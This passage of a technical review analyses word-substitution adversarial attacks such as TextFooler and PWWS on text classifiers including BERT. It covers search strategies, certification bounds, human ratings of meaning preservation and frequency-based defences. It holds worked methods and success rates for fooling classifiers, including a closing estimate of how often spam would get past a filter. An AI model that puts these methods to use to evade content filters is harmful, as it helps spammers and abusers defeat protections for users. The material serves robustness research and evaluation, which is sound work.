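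Lei and colleagues extend the proof to wider filters by treating each window as a single unit. Two swaps inside one window can still reinforce each other. For example, if another window already gives a response of 1.0, a first swap that raises this window's response to 0.8 gains nothing, but a second swap that raises it to 1.6 gains 0.6.

The other network is recurrent, with a running memory that consists of a single number $h_t$:

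$$h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + \mathbf{m}^\top \mathbf{v}_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_{t-1}$ is a word's embedding, $w$ is positive, and the activation function $\phi$ never decreases and is concave, so equal increases in its input raise its output by less and less. A swap that raises the memory moves the network to a flatter part of the curve, where other swaps have less effect. Each word also has the same best substitute whatever the other words are, so the problem with options A and B can't arise. But common activation functions don't meet the concavity condition. ReLU is convex, and the sigmoid and tanh functions are concave only for positive inputs.

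The networks in the experiments were more realistic and didn't meet the theorems' conditions. The WordCNN's filters spanned three words, and the LSTM had 512 hidden units. Lei and colleagues' own attack picks the five words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of their substitutes before making a change. These are the success rates against the WordCNN when each attack could replace up to 20% of the words.

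| Search | Fake news | Spam | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate from gradients | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Up to five words at a time | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The five-word search took about a quarter as long as ordinary greedy search and succeeded much more often. One explanation is that some swaps work better together. Lei and colleagues suggest another. They left 5% dropout on during the attack, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and this noise could hide the effect of a single swap. So we can't tell from these results how much worse greedy search would do than the five-word search against a classifier that gives the same answer every time.

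### Why the theory is only suggestive for BERT

In BERT, each word can affect how the network represents every other word, through many layers with positive and negative weights. This design does not guarantee diminishing returns. Removing the redundant adjectives from "a superb brilliant film" gives increasing returns, because removing one has little effect until the other is gone.

The softmax layer also breaks submodularity. Suppose the true label's log-odds start at 4.0 and each of three swaps lowers them by 1.5. The label's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.92, then to 0.73 and 0.38, so each drop is larger than the last. With two labels, this doesn't change which swaps greedy search picks, because the swap that lowers the log-odds most also lowers the probability most.

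In an appendix, Yoo and colleagues suggest that the attack problem "may be approximately submodular" for transformers such as BERT. They don't test this directly. Greedy search comes close to beam search in most of their results, but that could also happen if many different combinations of swaps flip the label, since the attacker needs to find only one. A direct test would measure a swap's effect before and after other words change.

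### Scores that go out of date

A ranking attack doesn't return to a word after later substitutions change the effect of replacing it. Suppose a review praises "a crisp script" and the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.90. TextFooler reaches "crisp" first, finds that its only substitute, "brisk", would raise the probability to 0.91, and leaves the word alone. It then replaces "script" with "screenplay", which lowers the probability to 0.70. Replacing "crisp" with "brisk" would now lower it to 0.45 and flip the label, but TextFooler doesn't test "crisp" again. Full greedy search would test it again and succeed.

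TextFooler's lists of allowed substitutes can also change during the attack, because its sentence filter depends on the current text. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* compares TextFooler with a version that fixes every list in advance, using the original text. The two performed comparably, so the changes to the lists probably matter little.

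Full greedy search also fails when two swaps work only as a pair. In the next example, the review is "a moving and funny story", and each cell gives the classifier's probability for the true label, positive.

| | funny | amusing | comical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **moving** | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| **touching** | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| **stirring** | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Only "a stirring and comical story" fools the classifier. TextFooler replaces "moving" with "touching" and then "funny" with "amusing", and ends at 0.88. It produces the same text if it starts with "funny". PWWS also chooses "touching" and "amusing", because each lowers the probability of the correct class the most on its own. Full greedy search makes the same two swaps.

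Beam search finds the pair if it keeps all four texts with one swap, including the two that look worse than the original. In this example, an attacker could also test all eight altered texts.

### Picking substitutes almost blindly

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the search by estimating which direction in embedding space would do the most damage. Their method did little better than existing ones, so they tested how well an attack could do with hardly any search.

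Three simple attacks visit the words in random order and test only one substitute for each word: the nearest neighbour in embedding space, the farthest neighbour allowed, or a random one. Each attack keeps a substitute if it moves the prediction towards a wrong label. A fourth attack also picks substitutes at random, but it keeps returning to the words until the label flips or it reaches a limit.

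Berger and colleagues attacked BERT under Yoo and colleagues' strict constraints, then again allowing any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours to replace it. The table shows the results on MR, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search | Success, strict constraints | Success, no constraints | Words changed, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 20.6% (35.0) | 100.0% (1,111.5) | 9.2% |
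| Unknown-token ranking | 17.8% (30.1) | 99.6% (153.8) | 16.6% |
| Random order, best substitute | 16.8% (12.5) | 99.6% (172.8) | 20.2% |
| Random order, farthest substitute | 12.3% (5.3) | 78.3% (10.6) | 27.1% |
| Random order, random substitute | 11.5% (5.4) | 68.3% (12.2) | 50.6% |
| Random order, nearest substitute | 11.1% (5.4) | 55.5% (13.1) | 30.0% |
| Repeated random choice | 17.3% (15.1) | 98.7% (15.9) | 37.5% |

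The search space mattered far more than the search method. Removing the constraints raised the ranking attack's success rate by 82 points, while replacing the ranking with full greedy search raised it by only three points under the strict constraints and by less than half a point without them. On SNLI, removing the constraints raised the ranking attack's success rate from 19.6% to 100%.

The strict constraints leave few altered texts to search. At a word similarity of at least 0.9, words in the embedding vocabulary have 0.72 neighbours on average, and those with at least one neighbour average 2.63. If five words in a review had three substitutes each, there would be 1,023 altered texts, few enough to test them all.

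Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict and its target models too easy to fool for useful research on search methods. Their further claim that almost any choice of substitute works is too strong. Testing one random substitute per word succeeded only 56% as often as full greedy search on MR under the strict constraints, and 51% on SNLI. Repeated random choice succeeded nearly as often as full greedy search, but unlike the other methods, it could change the same word more than once.

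Without constraints, the attack fooled BERT on nearly every MR review with about 16 queries. But it changed more than a third of the words, so many of the altered reviews probably no longer meant the same thing.

### How many texts an attack misses

After-attack accuracy can overstate a classifier's robustness, because an attack may fail on a text even though some altered version of it would fool the classifier. Exhaustive search would find that version, but it is practical only when the attacker can make few changes.

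*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) tests shallow convolutional networks on every altered text that its rules allow. A film-review sentence had as many as 5,136 altered versions with up to three synonym swaps, and as many as 1,436,026 with up to three typing errors. The paper compares this search with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each change.

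*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) makes a similar comparison for a network that classifies film-review sentences, allowing up to two synonym swaps alongside other edits. In the table, worst-case accuracy is the share of texts the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. The last column is calculated from the three accuracies.

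| Source | Changes allowed | Original accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Worst-case accuracy | Share of vulnerable texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3 synonyms | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 typing errors | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations* | 2 synonyms, 2 deleted stop words | 82.4% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 75% |
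| *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations* | The same, plus 2 repeated words | 82.4% | 54.8% | 42.4% | 69% |

When limited to synonyms, HotFlip found nine in ten of the vulnerable texts, but it missed more when other edits made the search space larger. The gap was widest after Huang and colleagues trained a network on texts that HotFlip had altered with typing errors. That network kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% under exhaustive search. A defence can therefore look strong only because it was tested with a weak attack.

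These figures probably understate how many vulnerable texts a query-based greedy attack would find. HotFlip missed one text that needed only a single swap, from "provides" to "gives", because its gradient estimate failed to identify that swap. A full greedy search would have tested it in the first round.

Yoo and colleagues' benchmark can show whether the ranking misses successful attacks on BERT. If another method fools the model on more texts than the ranking does, the ranking must have missed some. The benchmark also includes particle swarm optimization, which keeps 60 altered texts at a time and combines the successful ones over up to 20 rounds. The next table compares the unknown-token ranking with the most successful method in each search space.

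| Dataset and substitutes | Ranking | Best method | Largest possible share found by the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embeddings | 33.2% | 47.2% | 70% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 92.3% | 96.6% | 96% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 55.3% | 74.9% | 74% |
| MR, embeddings | 17.8% | 21.8% | 82% |
| MR, HowNet | 53.6% | 82.4% | 65% |
| MR, WordNet | 55.6% | 65.8% | 84% |
| SNLI, embeddings | 19.3% | 20.1% | 96% |
| SNLI, HowNet | 85.1% | 89.4% | 95% |
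| SNLI, WordNet | 47.3% | 52.6% | 90% |

One greedy pass found at most 65% to 96% of the texts that could be altered to fool BERT. The shares may be lower because even the best method can miss some of these texts. The ranking did best on SNLI, where one or two swaps are often enough. On Yelp with WordNet, particle swarm optimization fooled BERT on about 20 more reviews per hundred, but it used an average of 28,971 queries per success, compared with 232 for the greedy pass.

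### Proving that no combination works

A certificate proves that no allowed combination of swaps can change the label. Interval bound propagation produces one by calculating, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each part of the network could take under those swaps. If the lowest score in the true label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range, the text is certified. Huang and colleagues needed only two passes through the network for this check, regardless of how many altered texts were possible.

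The bounds are often too loose to be useful, because the ranges include values that no real text would produce. A text without a certificate may therefore still be safe. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) and Huang and colleagues both train the network to keep the bounds tight. In Huang and colleagues' word-level test, this raised worst-case accuracy from 69.8% to 76.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.8% to 81.7%.

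In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimate how far a text's embeddings can move before the label changes. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on that distance, and a certificate gives a lower limit. For some IMDB reviews, they proved that replacing any single word, even with an unrelated one, couldn't change a convolutional network's label, so a better search wouldn't help a one-word attack on those reviews succeed.

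Certificates are much harder to obtain for BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds grow exponentially with a network's depth and become too loose to use on BERT. The paper certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, but only for models trained with its own method. *SAFER* (2020) notes that without extra information about a model's structure, certification requires checking every candidate text. This is infeasible for an ordinary BERT on a long review, so the exact share of vulnerable texts that TextFooler misses there is unknown.

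## How loose rules on synonyms raised the success rate

It takes human readers to tell whether a successful attack made the classifier err or changed what the text says.

### The first human ratings

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 MR reviews altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT. The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also rated each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The MR average means that they called between 82% and 91% of the reviews similar, depending on how many of the rest they found ambiguous.

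Ren and colleagues hired six crowd workers to label original texts and texts altered by PWWS. When PWWS altered IMDB reviews to fool the WordCNN, the workers' accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the network's fell from 99% to 22%. When it altered reviews to fool the LSTM, the workers' accuracy fell from 93% to 88% and the network's from 86% to 12%.

The attack looks worse on the news texts, where the workers' accuracy fell from 63.9% to 58.0% and the char-CNN's from 81% to 69%. People lost about half as much accuracy as the network did, which suggests that some of the swaps made the topic harder for anyone to recognise. With only 100 texts, this could also be partly chance.

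A text can keep its label even when its meaning changes a lot. If "a tense thriller about a kidnapping" becomes "a taut thriller about a burglary", the review is still positive but describes a different film. High agreement on labels therefore doesn't show that the attack used synonyms.

### What the judges were asked

Morris and colleagues questioned crowd workers more directly, showing them each altered text beside its original with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful TextFooler attacks per dataset.

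The average rating was 3.41 on IMDB, 3.05 on Yelp and 3.37 on MR, or 3.28 overall. That is close to "not sure" and well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum Morris and colleagues propose for a valid attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the MR rating would be 0.59, compared with 0.91 from Jin and colleagues' judges.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two samples also targeted different models and had different judges. A 20-word review with three replaced words still shares 17 words with the original, so a judge who is asked about similarity can reasonably call the two texts similar even if one of the three words reverses the opinion. Morris and colleagues warn that a ready-made questionnaire on Amazon's crowdsourcing service has this flaw.

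They didn't ask the same judges both questions, but a pilot study by another group shows how easily judges can misunderstand the task. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked workers whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning of a sentence. In the first run, many workers said yes even for "good" and "bad". Hauser and colleagues then added an example and a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context.

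The same issue affects grammar. Jin and colleagues' judges rated each text on its own and scored the altered ones almost as highly as the originals. Morris and colleagues ran both versions through LanguageTool, a grammar checker based mainly on hand-written rules, which found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting a plural noun after "a", as in "a grates, lanky flick". In 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or a second attack, the number of these errors rose from 20 to 294.

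Workers also guessed whether individual MR reviews were real or altered by a computer. They flagged 57.0% of TextFooler's reviews as altered, compared with 18.6% of the originals, so many of the altered reviews were noticeably odd.

### Success under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints to find out how much of the attack's success depended on poor substitutes. They first asked workers about pairs of words and chose 0.9 as the minimum word similarity. With that minimum, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, the level at which judges on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect.

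The table gives success rates against BERT. Each of the last three columns gives the rate with one of the new rules removed and the other two kept.

| Dataset | TextFooler | All strict rules | No word rule | No sentence rule | No grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
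| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |

The attack success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. If BERT starts with 86.0% accuracy on MR, a success rate of 10.6% leaves it with about 77% accuracy instead of 11.5%. The judges' scores for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, so the Yelp score was still slightly below "agree".

The word rule had the largest effect. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even though the sentence and grammar rules still applied. The grammar rule alone blocked very few attacks, probably because most ungrammatical substitutes also failed one of the other checks.

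Morris and colleagues also publish ten randomly chosen MR reviews. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them, and the stricter attack on one. BERT was hardly wrong on some of the nine. TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT changed its label to negative. In the one review where the stricter attack succeeded, it changed "clever bits" to "clever traits", which is closer in meaning, but BERT's confidence in the original label had been only 60.8%.

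Looser rules also explain why TextFooler's search appeared better than that of its main rival, a genetic attack. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most promising ones over several rounds. Jin and colleagues reported success rates on SNLI of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack, but the genetic attack used a stricter rule for substitutes. Morris and colleagues later compared the two searches on MR under the same constraints.

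| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy ranking | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy ranking | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than the greedy search under both sets of rules, but it used 42 times as many queries under the loose rules and over 160 times as many under the strict ones. The choice of rules changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for the choice of search.

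Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's original thresholds but made its sentence check compare each altered text with the original text instead of the previous version. The success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Removing the check from the published attack had raised the rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the check had blocked very little, largely because it compared the wrong pair of texts.

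This also qualifies the finding that the word rule matters most, because a sentence check's apparent importance can vary widely between experiments, depending on which texts it compares.

Similarly loose rules lie behind Wang and Lin's 2025 figures for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3.

### Whether 0.98 suits both long and short texts

Morris and colleagues measured sentence similarity with a BERT model trained for that task, whereas TextFooler used the Universal Sentence Encoder. The two encoders can score the same pair of sentences differently, so the 0.98 threshold Morris and colleagues used can't be compared directly with the 0.88 implied by TextFooler's code.

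The length of the text also matters. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that a single swap changes the similarity score less as the text gets longer. A simplified encoder shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it averages the vectors of a text's $n$ words, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The attacker replaces $k$ words with substitutes that each have a cosine similarity of $s$ to the word they replace and none to the other words. The similarity between the two texts is then

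$$1 - \frac{k(1-s)}{n}$$

A threshold of 0.98 requires $k(1-s)$ to be at most $0.02n$.

| Text | Words | Lowest word similarity for a single swap | Unrelated words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hypothesis | 8 | 0.84 | 0 |
| MR review | 20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Yelp review | 152 | no minimum | 3 |
| IMDB review | 215 | no minimum | 4 |

Under this model, the threshold could reject a reasonable synonym in an eight-word hypothesis, yet accept four completely unrelated words in an IMDB review, which can easily be enough to reverse the reviewer's verdict. TextFooler's 15-word window would remove the difference between medium and long texts, because a single swap in either would need a word similarity of at least 0.70.

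Real encoders do more than average words, but some evidence suggests the same effect. Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores rose when they encoded whole news articles instead of 15-word windows. In the tests without the word rule, the stricter attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews but only 52.9% of the much shorter MR reviews, which is consistent with averaging. SNLI doesn't fit this pattern, since its hypotheses are the shortest texts and the attack succeeded on 69.8%. One swap is often enough there, and the encoder may also have processed the premise with the hypothesis, making the text longer.

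When both rules applied, the judges gave long and short texts similar scores, so the 0.98 threshold worked acceptably alongside the word rule. On its own, the threshold would be too lenient for an IMDB review, but the word rule doesn't depend on length and probably kept bad substitutes out of the long reviews.

Hauser and colleagues criticise these thresholds for also excluding good swaps. Morris and colleagues chose the similarity at which people agreed on average, but people also accept some less similar substitutes, which the strict attack cannot use. A careful attacker could therefore succeed more often than the strict attack does. When Hauser and colleagues used milder thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, always comparing with the original text, TextFooler still succeeded on only 7.5% of AG's News articles and 11.1% of Yelp reviews.

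### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues make the strongest claim against these attacks, that 96% to 99% of successful ones don't preserve meaning. They examined PWWS, TextFooler and two attacks that take substitutes from BERT's guesses at a hidden word. They estimated the percentages from ratings of individual word swaps, using a formula to extend the ratings to whole texts, rather than having people read whole texts and count the bad ones.

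For each attack, workers rated 100 swaps shown as pairs of words and another 100 shown within an 11-word window. They rated whether each swap preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |

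Most swaps in both attacks failed even this moderate standard. The 24% is based on 100 swaps, so its margin of error is about eight points, which is too small to put the general result in doubt.

Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If a share $q$ of all swaps are valid and a share $p(i)$ of attacked texts have $i$ swaps, they estimate the share of valid texts as

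$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one swap, 5.8% after two, and 1.4% after three. Since most attacks replace several words, the estimated share of valid texts is only about 4% for TextFooler and slightly lower for PWWS.

The formula assumes that the validity of each swap is independent of the others in the same text, but valid swaps may cluster. A review full of common adjectives gives the attacker more good synonyms to choose from than one full of names and technical terms. Suppose every text has three swaps and 24% of all swaps are valid. If validity is independent, all three swaps are valid in 1.4% of texts, but if the valid swaps all occur in the same texts, the figure is 24%. The study didn't measure clustering, so the true share of valid texts could be well above 4%.

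Hauser and colleagues argue that the assumption is more likely to make their estimate too generous. One reason they give is that a reader who accepts two changes separately may reject them together. This is plausible, though they didn't test it.

Their other reason is that most of the attacks, including TextFooler, choose the last swap for its similarity, which makes it milder than the rest. This supports their argument for texts with several swaps. If the two swaps in a text have a 14% and a 34% chance of being valid, the text has a 4.8% chance, less than the 5.8% from using the average of 24% for both. But when a text has only one swap, that swap is also the last, so it should be better than average. The formula therefore underestimates the chance that these texts are valid, and they contribute a large part of the estimate.

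The 96–99% figure also depends on a strict definition, under which one bad synonym makes a 150-word review invalid even if the other 15 are good. Many readers would say that such a review still means roughly the same thing. The ratings of single swaps are therefore more reliable, and they already contradict the idea that these attacks mostly use synonyms.

### Wrong senses and wrong endings

PWWS lost far more than TextFooler when workers saw its swaps in context. Chiang and Lee found the reason in 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG's News articles to fool BERT. They used software to identify the sense in which the article used each replaced word. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were WordNet synonyms in that sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

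Changing "My Little Pony" to "My Little Jigger" is one such wrong-sense swap. But WordNet separates senses very finely, and software that identifies senses makes mistakes, so some of the 75.4% may be acceptable. Still, the result is close to Hauser and colleagues' finding that 13% of PWWS swaps scored above 5 in context, even though their study used human judges instead of a dictionary.

TextFooler's candidate lists have a similar problem, since few of a word's nearest neighbours are synonyms. Raising the word-similarity threshold doesn't necessarily fix this, because different forms of the same word are often closer together in counter-fitted embeddings than synonyms are. A strict threshold therefore tends to keep "recommends" and "recommended" as replacements for "recommend" while rejecting "commend". Swapping one form of a word for another preserves the meaning but usually breaks the grammar.

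The stricter attack relied on LanguageTool to catch such errors. Chiang and Lee tested the program on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no mistakes. They changed the form of an average of 4.37 verbs per text, using a rule designed always to produce an error, and LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues say their stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors, but they measured this with LanguageTool, which had also filtered the texts, so the real number is probably well above zero.

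Morris proposes the term "second-order adversarial example" for an altered text that the similarity-checking model wrongly accepts as close in meaning to the original. In one of his examples, the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down", and an entailment model changes its answer from entailment to contradiction. The new answer is correct, but an attack with a lenient similarity check would count the change as a success.

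To see how common such failures are, he tried to fool two similarity measures by replacing at least three words in each text with antonyms. He compared the results with ordinary attacks that used WordNet synonyms to fool classifiers. At any given threshold, the synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attacks, which he takes as a sign that most reported adversarial texts may be real errors by the classifier. That inference is weak because he treats WordNet synonyms as safe, whereas Chiang and Lee found that most of the ones PWWS uses belong to the wrong sense of the original word.

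More usefully, he found that the Universal Sentence Encoder was a better filter than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, and he calls BERTScore nearly ineffective for this purpose. Yoo and colleagues used BERTScore in two of their three search spaces, so the success rates above 90% that they report with HowNet substitutes may include many texts whose meaning had changed.

### Rare words

Bad synonyms make many altered texts unfair tests, but the classifier also mislabels texts that people still understand. One likely reason is that the substitutes are rare. Hauser and colleagues reported the median number of times the original words and the substitutes occurred in BERT's fine-tuning data.

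| Dataset | Attack | Original word | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | TextFooler | 736 | 18 |
| AG's News | PWWS | 889 | 24 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 5,715 | 13 |

A sentiment classifier's training data may include thousands of labelled reviews that use "funny" but only a few that use "laughable", so its response to "laughable" depends much more on chance details of its training. The attacker tests many such rare words and keeps those that the classifier handles worst.

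*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for PWWS and three other attacks, and bases a defence on it. The defence replaces each rare word with the most common word among its WordNet synonyms and nearest neighbours, then checks whether the model's confidence in its predicted label falls sharply.

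For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa's prediction went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The defence replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which recovered the original sentence and its label.

The next table gives their results for RoBERTa on IMDB, where the model was 93.4% accurate before any attack. The frequencies are averages of natural logarithms, so a fall of 2.5 means the substitutes are about 12 times rarer.

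| Attack | Frequency of originals | Frequency of substitutes | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms of random words | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Most damaging synonyms of random words | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% | 75.4% |

The defence restored more than half of the accuracy lost to PWWS and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that rare words contribute to the errors, but it doesn't prove that rarity alone causes them, because replacing "odoriferous" with "sweet" also repairs the meaning.

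The random synonyms are strong evidence that rarity alone does not explain the attack's success. They were even rarer than the words PWWS chose, yet accuracy fell by only about six points. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each randomly chosen word barely changed the average word frequency but lowered accuracy to 41.5%. Rare words seem to give the attacker many inputs that the classifier handles unreliably, and the attacker finds the harmful ones by querying the classifier.

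Mozes and colleagues also restricted the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer substitutes to choose from, so this test can't show whether the attacks weakened because the substitutes were more common or because there were fewer of them.

Some substitutes are also associated with the wrong class. On Yelp, 74.6% of the words that PWWS removed were relatively more common in texts of the correct class, compared with 33.8% of the words it inserted. A classifier that only counted positive and negative words would make errors on these texts too. The figure for TextFooler's substitutes was 44.6%, closer to the 50% or so expected for words unrelated to sentiment.

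If unfamiliar words cause many of the errors, training on them should help. Hauser and colleagues added copies of the training texts with up to 40% of the words replaced by random neighbours, favouring less similar ones. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in accuracy on normal texts. Many successful attacks therefore depended on words the classifier could have learned to handle, although more than half still worked on AG's News.

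### Errors that remain errors

Some attacks still succeed under the strict rules. Morris and colleagues' first example is the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" flips BERT's prediction. This swap only changes the word's form, which strict thresholds tend to allow. The plural is a little odd, but the review still advises against watching and is as negative as before, so BERT's new prediction is clearly wrong.

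Even the looser attacks reveal many real errors in sentiment classification, according to the largest reader study. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine attacks that had fooled DistilBERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR reviews. In the first part of the survey, each participant labelled five originals and five altered texts without seeing the two versions of any text together.

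| Texts | Share given the correct label by readers |
|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% |

Readers' accuracy in labeling TextFooler's texts didn't differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals. They were less accurate on PWWS's texts, which fits its frequent use of synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, but they still labeled about three quarters of them correctly. DistilBERT had misclassified all the altered texts, because the study included only successful attacks.

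Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. Readers also disagreed with the official label for 11.2% of the original texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of that figure, averaged over the nine attacks.

These results are compatible with the low scores for meaning. Replacing "tremendous" with "gigantic" in a film review can leave the label unchanged, even if a careful writer wouldn't choose "gigantic" there. People can handle such a word, so a sentiment classifier should too. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment, so the same may not hold for entailment.

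Dyrmishi and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion because they also require the text to look natural. Readers identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a text that readers find suspicious or misunderstand is no real threat, because spam, phishing and fake news have to persuade people after passing the filter. This seems right for a phishing email that claims to come from a bank.

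Other attackers have less need for fluent text. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes an illegal PDF. The people who download it know someone has altered it and don't care, as long as the content is intact. Likewise, an abusive message can still hurt its target even if one word is strange.

An attacker who needs fluent text can read the results and discard the bad ones. Workers accepted 43% of TextFooler's altered MR reviews as real. Even under the strict rules, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. If a spammer wrote ten messages and each independently had a 10.6% chance of getting past the filter, at least one would get through 67% of the time.
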